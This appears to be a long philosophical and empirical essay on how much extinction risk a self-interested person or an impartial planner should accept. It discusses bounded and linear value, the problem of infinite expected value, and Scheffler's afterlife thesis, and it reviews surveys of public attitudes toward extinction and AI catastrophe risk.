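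Reckless choosers also tend to become obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than a century for certain, so is the same chance of living for ever. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants could build a magnificent utopia but are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They spend nearly everything on research into infinite value anyway, and carry on even as each failure makes success less likely. Bankman-Fried acknowledged the difficulty, telling Conversations with Tyler that the mathematics works nicely only while the numbers are finite, and that he knew of nobody who had thought about infinity and felt good about the answer.

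### Is timidity easier to accept for oneself?

A person's own extra years plausibly have a limited total value. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become tedious, and someone who has already lived ten thousand years might reasonably refuse to risk their remaining years for a million more.

Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical even of this. They compare two bets on a coin toss. The first gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion years come close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery matters more than all the additional happy years, and the person should choose the first bet. This conclusion is hard to accept, although few people have reliable intuitions about 10⁸⁰ years.

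A ceiling on value is less plausible for extra lives than for extra years of one life. Extra years may eventually repeat what a person has already done, but the billionth person has only one life, and it is as good for them as if they had been the first. A planner who counts that life for less because so many others exist no longer values lives equally. Some planners accept this, such as those who hold the variable-value view, but a self-interested person doesn't face this drawback.

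Timidity can also make a planner's choices depend on unrelated events. It seems natural for the value of another year of life to depend on how many years a person has already had, but much odder for the value of creating people here to depend on who lives in a distant galaxy.

Suppose that value has a ceiling of 1 and that a trillion good lives are worth 0.999. A distant galaxy, which nobody here can affect, has a 50 per cent chance of containing a trillion good lives and is otherwise empty. One project would create a trillion trillion lives here, but only if the galaxy is inhabited. The other has a 0.1 per cent chance of creating a trillion lives here, and can succeed only if the galaxy is empty. The first project adds at most 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.0005, to expected value. The second adds 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. The planner should therefore choose the second project, even though it is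 500 times less likely to succeed and would create a trillion times fewer lives.

Russell (2021) shows in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that separability, the principle behind this seemingly strong argument against timidity, also creates problems for recklessness. Separability means that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when we add the same distant lives to both.

Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more lives. X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each of their outcomes has one life fewer. Stochastic dominance ranks one prospect above another if the first is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some, so W is better than either X or Y. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one far away, should be better than X here and Y far away.

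But X and Y can depend on the same coin tosses as W, plus one extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each keep the right probabilities, yet together they always create twice as many lives as W, which is what two copies of W create. Since the two arrangements always give the same result, neither can be better than the other.

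Separability therefore can't always hold if only the number of good lives matters. Russell thinks restricted versions of it can still support recklessness, and he doesn't claim to know which side is right. The distant-galaxy example remains strange, but a reckless planner can't object to it on the grounds that distant lives never make a difference.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) uses stochastic dominance as a general theory of rational choice to try to justify maximizing expected value in ordinary cases while setting a principled limit for extreme bets. Under this rule, a planner considering Cowen's game in isolation may either play or decline, because neither option dominates. Playing gives a better chance of two Earths, while declining gives a better chance of at least one.

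### A ceiling on value

The usual way to avoid recklessness is to treat value as bounded. Once an outcome is close to the upper bound, no larger one can be much better, so even a small extra risk isn't worth taking. This is why, in Forethought's illustration, where the best feasible future scored 1, the common-sense utopia scored 0.8 with bounded value but only 0.0001 with linear value. The break-even risks of gambling that utopia for the best future were therefore 20 and 99.99 per cent respectively.

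The linear score is only an illustration, and a generous one. Forethought writes that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. If value is proportional to the number of settled stars, a planner who started with one star system would need 73 wins in a row at Cowen's odds to settle nearly all of the 10²² stars within reach, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2 × 10²¹. With linear value, the expected value of trying is still about four times that of staying at home.

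A bounded planner would stop much sooner. One curve that fits the score of 0.8 is

v(n) = 1 − 0.2ⁿ

where n is the size of the world measured in common-sense utopias. The break-even risk for doubling the world is then 0.2ⁿ / (1 + 0.2ⁿ).

| Size of the world before the bet | Break-even risk, linear value | Break-even risk, bounded value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 utopias | 50% | 49.6% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 46% |
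| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.2% |

If eight billion people were as happy, for as long, as the hundred billion in the common-sense utopia, their world would have a size of 0.08 and a break-even risk of 47 per cent. A planner with this curve would therefore narrowly refuse Cowen's gamble. After a few wins at better odds, the same planner would refuse almost any further risk.

Forethought's first objection is that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe would make little practical difference. The universe may be far larger than the part we can see, and probably contains many other civilizations. Everything humanity could ever do would then cover only a short stretch of the curve, and a short stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. However large the human future became, the planner would stay near the top row of the table and keep accepting risks of almost 50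 per cent.

Such a ceiling can also encourage long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia with records of an equally good past. Its historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide terrible suffering. If the records are true, the world's total value is already near the ceiling, and benefiting everyone alive adds almost nothing. A planner might therefore give up benefiting everyone if the records are true in order to benefit a few people in the unlikely event that they are false.

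The ceiling makes a real difference to humanity's choices only if it applies to humanity's own contribution. But a planner who adopts such a ceiling can violate stochastic dominance. Suppose a distant civilization has an even chance of containing ten billion good lives or none. One policy adds ten billion human lives in either case. Another adds 20.1 billion if the distant civilization is empty and 0.1 billion if it isn't. The first policy gives an even chance of 10 or 20 billion lives in total, and the second gives an even chance of 10.1 or 20.1 billion. The second is better for the universe, but a planner who cares only about humanity's contribution, with strongly diminishing returns, prefers the first because it guarantees ten billion human lives.

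Suffering creates another problem. A planner could cap the value of all the good in a future, cap the badness of all the suffering at the same level, and subtract the second from the first. Suppose that people flourish around almost all of the 10²² stars within reach, but one star system contains as much misery as a common-sense utopia in our solar system contains happiness. The good is worth almost 1 and the bad −0.8, so this future scores only about 0.2. The planner would rather keep the common-sense utopia, which scores 0.8, even if the larger future carried no risk.

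The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good first and apply the ceiling to what remains. But then a future in which a million galaxies of misery exactly balance the happiness elsewhere is worth no more than extinction, and adding one common-sense utopia raises its value to 0.8. Forethought finds it strange that such a tiny change could make so much difference. If the view also sets no lower limit on how bad a future can be, it may favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of one near the ceiling.

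These objections make a low ceiling on value look contrived, but a 99.99 per cent risk of extinction is just as hard to accept. Thinking linear value unlikely doesn't avoid the problem either, because on some ways of averaging across moral views, even slight confidence in it makes a person reckless.

### When the future has no expected value

Linear value also assumes that the future has an expected value. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that it may not have one.

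He begins with the Pasadena game. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads. They win 2 units if this happens on the first toss, lose 2 if it happens on the second, win 8/3 on the third, lose 4 on the fourth, and so on. The size of the prize or loss on toss n is 2ⁿ/n, and its probability is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value should be

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of the terms approaches about 0.69 in this order, but reordering them can make it approach any number. Nothing about the outcomes makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

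The game is odd, but Wilkinson describes a model of the far future that behaves in much the same way. Humanity spreads into settlements so far apart that the expansion of the universe eventually cuts them off from one another. Each settlement may found a new one or die out. If the two are equally likely, the expected number of settlements stays the same for ever, although the last one is certain to die out eventually. Adding up that constant number over endless years gives an infinite expected total.

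Wilkinson also supposes that life in the settlements could be bad on average instead of good. The calculation then adds an infinite positive amount to an infinite negative one, so the result is undefined even if the good case is more likely than the bad one.

Doubting the model doesn't help either. If the planner gives the model any probability above zero, the expected value of every option becomes undefined. Expected value theory then can't rank saving a child above doing nothing, or even rank two breakfast cereals as equally good when they lead to exactly the same prospects.

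The existential gamble excludes futures worse than nothing, so in this model F's expected value would be infinite rather than undefined. This is hardly an improvement, because a 1 per cent chance of F would have the same expected value as a 99 per cent chance.

One way out is to give extreme outcomes less weight, through bounded value or sufficiently strong diminishing returns. The impossibility of calculating expected value could thus be a reason to accept a ceiling, whatever one thinks of Cowen's game. Wilkinson shows that a planner who wants to stay risk-neutral has another option, which he calls invariant value. The planner ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, ignores a small fraction ε at each end, calculates the expected value of the rest, and sees what number the result approaches as ε shrinks:

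IV = lim (ε → 0) ∫ v(P) dP, from P = ε to 1 − ε

Here v(P) is the value of the outcome a fraction P of the way up the ranking. If good and bad futures are equally likely and equally extreme, they cancel out and the result is zero. To compare two options, the planner can apply the same method to the difference between them at each point in the ranking. By this method, saving the child is better than doing nothing, and reducing extinction risk is an improvement as long as good futures are more likely than bad ones.

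The method breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that a better option stay better when both options are mixed with the same third one. Trimming both ends equally may also seem arbitrary. Wilkinson replies that only equal trimming gives the intuitive answer when the good and bad possibilities are symmetrical. He admits that even this method might not work for some models of the future, in which case the argument for diminishing returns would apply again.

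The repair also makes the planner extremely reckless. If good futures are more likely than bad ones in the settlement model, any increase in the chance of reaching them is better than any finite benefit to people now alive. A planner who compared that F with a finite S would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty.

The same planner would also accept Cowen's bet. Two independent Earths are almost exactly twice as likely as one to lead to an extraordinarily large future, so taking a 51 per cent chance of two Earths, rather than keeping one for certain, makes such a future about 2 per cent more likely. After a win, the planner would play again for the same reason.

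## How far does a person's own good depend on humanity continuing?

In the discussion so far, a purely self-interested person regards human extinction as no worse than their own death. Most people also want their families to live on after them. Some philosophers argue that even a person who thinks only of themselves would lose more if humanity went extinct than if they died and humanity continued.

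### Dying alone and dying out

In Growiec and Prettner's model, a selfish person makes no distinction between m, their yearly chance of dying individually, and M, the yearly chance that humanity dies out. If every year they survive has a utility of 1, their expected lifetime utility is

EU = Σ (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ = 1/(m + M − mM)

A dynasty also has births, at a yearly rate b. If it starts with one member, and each member's year has a utility of 1, its expected utility is

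EV = Σ (1 − M)ᵗ(1 + b)ᵗ(1 − m)ᵗ

If births exactly replace deaths, (1 + b)(1 − m) equals 1, and the series adds up to 1/M.

Suppose m is 2.5 per cent and M is 0.1 per cent. The future is then worth 38.5 years to the individual and 1,000 years to the dynasty. If M doubles, the future's value to the individual falls by about 4 per cent, to 37.1 years, while its value to the dynasty falls by half, to 500 years.

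Few people care as much about a distant descendant as about themselves. In another version of the model, based on the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of the "selfish gene", a birth only partly makes up for a death, because a child carries about half of a parent's genes. If each birth makes up for half a death, a person counts their own 40 years, then 20 for the next generation, 10 for the one after, and so on. The total is 80 years, or 74 after allowing for extinction.

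The table shows how much each kind of chooser loses if M doubles. It also gives the break-even risk for a launch that would raise life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years but leave M at 0.1 per cent.

| Chooser | Value of the future | If M doubles | After a successful launch | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about themselves | 38.5 years | −4% | 584 years | 93% |
| Concern halves with each generation | 74 years | −7% | 737 years | 90% |
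| Cares equally about every generation | 1,000 years | −50% | 1,000 years | 0% |

The first two choosers are almost alike, even though the second cares nearly as much about all their descendants combined as about themselves. Extinction becomes a far greater loss than one's own death only if concern for descendants hardly fades. The third chooser refuses the launch however small the risk because, in a dynasty of constant size, longer lives mean fewer births and the same total years lived. But this chooser, like the impartial planner, would accept a 90 per cent risk if success also made humanity ten times safer.

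The evidence is mixed on how quickly people's actual concern for future generations fades. *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (Hiller 2023) cites a large literature in economics and psychology which finds that people heavily discount benefits to future generations. It also cites research on "generativity", a concern for future generations that psychologists observe especially in later life.

### Does a greater danger weaken the case for preventing it?

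A higher M makes every decision-maker in the model more impatient. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it, and offer this as one reason societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

A higher M reduces the value of investments that leave M unchanged. If a project will pay off in 50 years, the chance that anyone will be alive to benefit is 95 per cent when M is 0.1 per cent, and 90 per cent when M is 0.2 per cent. A higher M also reduces the value of removing one danger while others remain. Eliminating a one-off 1 per cent risk of extinction this year adds ten years to the dynasty's expected survival if M is 0.1 per cent, but only five if M is 0.2 per cent.

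A chooser who can lower M itself may have the opposite incentive. The table shows the largest share of each year's utility that a chooser would give up for a policy that permanently halves M.

| M before the policy | Selfish individual | Dynasty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 50% |
| 0.2% | 3.6% | 50% |
| 1% | 14% | 50% |

The individual will give up more as the danger grows, while the dynasty will always give up half of its utility. The paradox returns if the policy removes a fixed amount of risk instead of a fixed share. To cut M by 0.01 percentage points, the dynasty would give up 10 per cent of its utility when M is 0.1 per cent, but only 5 per cent when M is 0.2 per cent.

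The larger a newly discovered danger is, the stronger the reason to adopt a policy that would remove all of it. A dynasty would give up 9 per cent of its utility to remove a threat that had raised M from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent, and 50 per cent to remove one that had raised M from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner make an exception when people believe that an intervention, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI, will lower the risk. But nobody would pay for prevention they expected to fail, so the exception covers much of what the paradox was meant to explain.

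The added impatience is also small compared with people's existing impatience. Growiec and Prettner report that economists usually assume a discount rate of about 5 per cent a year, and that experiments on individuals find an average of about 33 per cent. For someone who already discounts by 5 per cent, doubling M from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent makes the future only about 2 per cent less valuable.

### A world with no successors

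The selfish individual in this model would lose nothing if humanity ended the day after their own natural death. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, thinks that few people would take such news so calmly. In his doomsday scenario, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. (By "afterlife" he means other people living on after us. Davidson, in *Death and the Afterlife*, points out that environmental ethicists had been discussing similar thought experiments for more than three decades.)

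Part of the horror of this scenario is that the asteroid would kill the people we love. Scheffler therefore adds an infertility scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has been born for 25 years. Everyone alive can live out their natural life, but no one will come after them.

He conjectures that people in this world would lose confidence in much of what they do. Cancer researchers would have little reason to continue, because a cure may be decades away and would mostly benefit later patients. Artists would lose their future audiences, and people who devote themselves to a tradition or a nation would know that it was about to disappear. More tentatively, he suggests that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might mean less, because we may think of a good life as having a place in a chain of generations. He expects friendship and relief from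 severe pain to remain important.

Scheffler then notes that world leaders hold no crisis meetings about the fact that everyone now alive will be dead before long. Yet people would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even though it would shorten nobody's life. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

Hiller objects that the infertility scenario combines two losses, since everyone now alive dies and nobody replaces them. He compares this to crossing a desert with a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. A traveller who loses the apples can survive on the oranges, and will die if the oranges are lost too, but this doesn't show that oranges are worth more than apples. To compare our own survival with humanity's, we would have to ask whether people would rather live indefinitely without successors or live a normal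 lifespan and have them. Hiller suspects that many would choose to live indefinitely.

The philosopher Mark Johnston, writing in Boston Review, argues that something can be necessary for everything we value without being what we value most. Otherwise we would have to say that the Big Bang matters more to us than our families. Scheffler anticipated a similar objection. He says that a mineral deficiency might make all our activities seem pointless, but it wouldn't give us a reason to think them pointless, as the end of humanity would. This reply is fair, but it doesn't show how humanity's survival compares in importance with our own. Johnston proposes fairer tests, in which humanity can survive only if everyone we love dies now, and admits that he doesn't know how he would choose.

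### Interest and concern

People can care about things that aren't in their own interest. Someone who leaves money to a hospital cares about its future patients, but their recovery won't make the donor's life longer or happier. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman imagines that we expect happy, intelligent beings to evolve on a distant planet, then learn that a black hole will destroy the planet before they do. He thinks it would be appropriate to lament the news even though nobody is worse off.

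The doomsday and infertility scenarios are good evidence that people care about what happens after they die. They are also some evidence about people's interests, because a person's life is worse if they have lost confidence in nearly everything they do. According to Boston Review, the philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt made this point in their replies to Scheffler, arguing that our reasons to avoid these scenarios are largely self-regarding.

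But this loss comes from living in a world that people know is ending. When an existential gamble fails, everyone dies at once, so nobody is left to become demoralized. For a self-interested person, dying with everyone else is worse than dying while others survive only if humanity's end lowers the value of the life they have already lived.

Scheffler thinks we tacitly accept something like this. If a drug made people in the infertile world falsely believe that humanity would continue, their work would seem worthwhile again. But we wouldn't consider the drug as good as a real future, so we apparently think the value of their work depends on what will actually happen. He concedes that we might be wrong. He finds it hard to deny that cancer research would lose value, but is less sure about scholarship, such as a historian's research on the Bulgarian army.

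The argument also has to connect the value of a person's work to the quality of their life. Timmerman considers the principle that, other things being equal, meaningful projects make a person better off, but calls it controversial and takes no position on it. If it is true, a cancer researcher who dies along with everyone else loses something she would have kept if she had died alone, because her colleagues would have continued the work. Someone who lives for good food and card games loses little or nothing more by dying with everyone else than by dying alone.

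### Would life lose its point?

People in an infertile world might adapt. Timmerman observes that most jobs serve people who are already alive, and that a cancer researcher could fight global poverty instead. People could also stop making sacrifices for later generations, such as saving fuel. He compares them to a family who spend years preparing to visit the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. The family are right to be sorry, but they go on other outings and have a better holiday than they would have had.

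Adaptation could make an infertile world much less bad if society keeps working and people have years left to find new projects. It can't help anyone who dies in a sudden extinction.

Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would accept it as we accept our own mortality, but this is speculation. He also doubts that people in the infertile world would despair only because no one would look after them in old age. He thinks they would see their situation as a catastrophe even if robots could provide the care.

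Another objection is that many things are good whether or not later generations exist. Timmerman imagines an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition, with no photographs allowed. If she learns that humanity has become infertile, the same guests will still enjoy the same sculpture before it melts. Johnston argues similarly in Boston Review that the joy of eating, dancing and talking with friends is justified whatever happens later. These examples suggest that only part of a life's value depends on humanity's future.

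Everyone also knows that humanity will end some day. In the film *Annie Hall*, young Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. Scheffler thinks it is enough for us if humanity survives for a healthy and indefinitely long period after we die. He has no firm explanation for this, but suspects that we don't know how to think about billions of years.

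Johnston argues in Boston Review that the problem is more serious. If a life can be worthwhile only when later lives are worthwhile too, then the last generation's lives are not worthwhile, because no one comes after them. But then the lives of the generation before it aren't either, and so on back to the first humans. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which collapses when new people stop joining.

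The collapse happens only if the value of a life depends entirely on later ones. Suppose instead that a share d of each generation's value depends on how well the next generation's lives go. The last generation then has 1 − d of the full value, the one before it has 1 − d², and the nth from the end has

1 − dⁿ

If d is a half, the last generation has 50 per cent of the full value, the one before it has 75 per cent, and the tenth from the end has 99.9 per cent. A distant extinction therefore gives Alvy almost no reason to skip his homework. But a self-interested person also has almost no reason to care whether humanity lasts for ten more generations or ten thousand. Boston Review similarly concludes from Wolf and Frankfurt's replies that protecting the distant future would still require benevolence.

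### The effect on the break-even risk

If Scheffler is right, the self-interested break-even risk should usually be lower, but not by much. Suppose a person has lived 30 years and has 40 left, and extinction would destroy half the value of the 30 years already lived. If an empty universe is still valued at zero, declining the gamble is now worth 40 + 15 = 55 years and success is worth 1,415. The table shows the break-even risks for two of Bostrom's examples, where the alternative is never launching.

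| Value of past years lost in extinction | Success gives 1,400 years | Success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 33% |
| Half | 96% | 27% |
| All | 95% | 22% |

The effect is small when the person stands to gain 1,400 years, because extinction can take away only the value of their life so far. It is also small when the alternative is to wait while research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Even if extinction destroyed all the value of the past 30 years, the break-even risk of 19 per cent would fall by less than half a percentage point.

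The same view can make someone willing to accept a greater risk if declining the gamble would leave the present generation without successors. If people in that world lived out their 40 years but each year was only half as good for them, declining would be worth 20 years, and the break-even risk would rise to about 99 per cent.

Concern for humanity has no such limit. Metz (2016) argues in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race* that our attachment to humanity gives us reason to abhor its end, whether or not we contribute to its future. Someone with this attachment may count extinction as a far greater loss than anything in their own life, but they are no longer purely self-interested.

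Scheffler says he would rather die soon and have humanity survive than live longer as the only human left. This reveals little about how much he cares about humanity, because he would also rather die along with everyone else than live on alone. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a better test to him, in which you choose either to die now and have humanity survive or to live to old age and have humanity end when you do.

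Someone with 40 years left who chose to die now so that humanity would survive would be valuing its survival at more than 40 years of their own life. If they valued it only slightly more than that, their break-even risk for the 1,400-year gamble would still be about 94 per cent. For that risk to fall to 50 per cent, they would have to prefer dying today, with humanity surviving, to living another 1,320 years in a world that ended with them.

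## What do people actually judge about extinction and risk?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction destroys the whole future. He predicted most people would disagree with him.

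Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested the prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes that kill 80 or 100 per cent of people, to make recovery from the smaller one more plausible. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater: between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The table shows how many chose the second difference, which the researchers describe as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

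| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes kill 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophes kill 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Catastrophes leave 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
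| People die, but any surviving humanity has a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples, from left to right, had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people, and each participant saw one version. The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in a different order, including 17 per cent of the British participants and 34 per cent of the students who saw the basic version.

If we define value by preferences between gambles, someone who finds extinction uniquely bad would rather have 80 per cent of people die for certain than toss a coin between no catastrophe and extinction. Most participants' answers to the basic question imply that they should prefer the coin toss. But Schubert and colleagues asked only about badness, and many people might have rejected the gamble.

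A purely self-interested person would also give the majority answer. The smaller catastrophe lowers their chance of survival by 80 percentage points, and killing everyone lowers it by only the remaining 20. A planner who counts only existing people gets the same ratio, so answers to the basic question can't distinguish self-concern from concern for everyone alive.

Neither of these choosers would change their answer if they learned that survivors' descendants would live in a utopia. But most participants who read about the utopia gave the other answer, which is good evidence that people care about the long future when someone describes it to them. However, only the utopia version mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some participants may have been thinking of that loss rather than of future people's happiness.

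Nobody's own life is at stake in the zebra version, yet most people still thought the first 80 per cent of deaths mattered more than the last 20, so fear of death can't fully explain the majority answer. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on immediate suffering, and that this concern is weaker for zebras. People may also be more used to thinking of animals than of humans as species that need conserving.

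The sterilization version resembles Scheffler's infertile world and comes closest to separating a participant's own death from the loss of humanity's future. It still affects participants personally, since they might want children or worry about who will look after them in old age. In the US sample, the difference from the basic version was also small enough to be due to chance.

Schubert suggests in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the research, that these judgements may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have thought little about the questions. A preliminary study of 183 Americans found a similar lack of firm views about creating people. When asked whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence, they gave an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

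### Lives now and lives later

People care less about others who are further away in time, even when their own survival isn't involved. Law et al. (2024), in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, ran six studies with 5,095 Americans. In the first, participants chose between saving one person today for certain and a chance of saving ten people in the future. The further in the future the ten people were, the higher the chance participants required to choose them.

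In two later studies, participants compared a 50 per cent chance of saving one person today with a chance of saving either one or ten people in the future. The table gives the average chance of saving the future people at which participants found the two options equally good. The weights, calculated from those averages, show how much participants valued each future life relative to a life today.

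| Years ahead | Chance needed to save one person | Weight of each life | Chance needed to save ten people | Weight of each life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.4% | 86% | 51.8% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 60.1% | 83% | 56.6% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 62.1% | 81% | 60.5% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 65.5% | 76% | 62.7% | 8% |

Distance in time makes surprisingly little difference to people's judgments. By comparison, discounting lives by 1 per cent a year would give someone living 100 years from now 37 per cent of the weight of someone alive today, and someone living 1,000 years from now almost none.

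The number of lives also makes little difference. If one person in 100 years counts for 86 per cent as much as a person today, a 6 per cent chance of saving ten such people should be enough, but participants wanted 52 per cent. An impartial planner who adds up lives is therefore doing something these participants hardly did.

The exact weights depend on how the question is asked. When the future person's chance of rescue stayed at 50 per cent and the present person's chance varied, the weight of one future life was 73 per cent at 100 years and 44 per cent at 100,000. The averages include only people who switched clearly from one option to the other at every distance in time, so they may leave out anyone who would always save the person alive today, whatever the odds. Judging by the reported statistics, the averages cover about 64 of the 246 people in the first study, and 154 of 489 and 203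 of 499 in the two studies in the table.

Some of what looks like indifference to future people is doubt that anyone can help them. Law et al. told some participants that experts were at best 10 per cent certain that present efforts could reduce future dangers, and told others that the figure was 90 per cent. In a study of 1,803 people, those given the higher figure expressed more concern for future generations, though the difference was at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. A similar study of 960 people found no statistically significant effect.

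### Priorities and arithmetic

People can think that human extinction would be bad and has a real chance of happening without making its prevention society's highest priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, four in the United States and one in China, with 2,147 participants in total. In the three studies that included the question, 66 to 70 per cent of participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good. The median American participant put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, but said it would have to be 30 per cent before prevention should be society's highest priority. The median Chinese participant's figures were 15 and 40 per cent.

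These answers also depend on how researchers ask. In a sample of 185 Americans, 63 per cent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. But 71 per cent said the chance of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate for this to be the very highest priority, so at least a third of the sample contradicted themselves. When another group ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

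Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing people's priorities. Some participants first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median chance of human extinction they required from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they gave extinction no higher priority when comparing it directly with other issues. Others took a short course in expected value, which changed neither the required chance nor their priorities.

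The required chance isn't a break-even risk. Someone might put healthcare first because they think money achieves more there, and still refuse any gamble that added a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Coleman and colleagues also say they did not rigorously examine how much concern for people alive today affected participants' answers.

Some differences between the public and an ideal planner may come from mistakes in arithmetic. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent dangers. Humanity has to survive all three, so the chances multiply:

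P(survival) = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Here sᵢ is the chance of surviving danger i if nobody spends anything on it, vᵢ is the share of the budget it receives, and aᵢ is how much spending the whole budget on it would add to that chance. The best plan favours dangers with a low sᵢ/aᵢ.

Suppose that humanity has a 20 per cent chance of surviving a pandemic, 45 per cent of surviving a war and 80 per cent of surviving an asteroid. Spending the whole budget on one threat would add 20 percentage points for the pandemic, 30 for the war or 10 for the asteroid. The best plan spends three-quarters of the budget on the pandemic and a quarter on the war, which gives a 14.7 per cent chance of surviving all three. An even split gives 12.2 per cent, and spending everything on the war, where it adds the most percentage points, gives 12.0 per cent. Each point added to the chance of surviving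 the pandemic is worth more because that chance is the smallest, so the point increases it by a larger proportion.

Participants spread the money too evenly. They noticed where spending would achieve most, but gave too little to the dangers humanity was least likely to survive. They did no better when Elga and colleagues showed them how much the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival. The results exclude more than 40 per cent of the people recruited, because they did not finish or failed an attention check, so the general public might do worse.

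The errors aren't evidence of whether people are selfish, because a person who cared only about surviving these dangers would want the same division as a planner who cared only about humanity. But people who misjudge how risks combine may also state a break-even risk that doesn't match their values.

### What risk would people accept from AI?

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians that comes close to measuring a break-even risk. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. This fits the guesses by Häggström and an online commenter that the average person would accept at most a 1 per cent risk.

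Self-interest alone would permit a much higher risk. A person with 40 years left who could gain another 20 breaks even at a 33 per cent risk of catastrophe, or 26 per cent with the diminishing returns Bostrom assumes. They would refuse a 1 per cent risk only if they thought their chance of getting the extra years was below about 2 per cent. If some people would survive the catastrophe, this person should accept even more risk.

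People who refused may have been thinking of future generations or objecting to gambling with other people's lives. They may also have distrusted the offer, since only 23 per cent of the sample trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe. A planner who thinks humanity can have a safe, flourishing future without the gamble would also refuse.

People also refuse tiny risks when only their own life is at stake. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses a 1998 experiment in which Chanel and Chichilnisky offered people $220,000 (presumably hypothetical) to swallow one of a billion identical pills, one of which was deadly. About half refused. By Bostrom's figures, a healthy person in their early twenties runs the same risk of dying every 45 seconds. If the people who refused were maximizing expected value in dollars, they would have to value their lives at more than $220 trillion.

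In the British study of seizures, by contrast, the average participant accepted about a 50 per cent risk of death to avoid ten years with one mild seizure a year. Purely personal limits can therefore vary from less than one in a billion to one in two, depending on the question, so a 1 per cent limit in a survey about AI is weak evidence of how much anyone cares about humanity. Comparing how randomly chosen groups answer slightly different versions of the same question would be more informative.

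Noetel also reports that 80 per cent of the Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent. An impartial planner would agree. So would a self-interested person who expected AI to lengthen their life enormously, if their chance of dying during the delay was below about 4.5 per cent. This might be true of most young adults but not of the old. Someone who expected no personal benefit from AI would lose nothing by waiting.

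A majority supported even a 50-year delay. Many adults would not live to see the end of it, so their support is hard to explain by self-interest if they expected AI to extend their lives, but easy otherwise.

American polls are hard to interpret for the same reason. In a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, 64 per cent of adults wanted an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. Extinction was among the most common reasons given for not developing it. But people who give that reason could be thinking of their own death, their children's deaths or the loss of everyone who might come later.

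*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent of all voters ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, so the belief seems to have had almost no effect on their priorities. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a person can worry about more than two things. A self-interested voter who expected extinction in three hundred years could also ignore it without being inconsistent.

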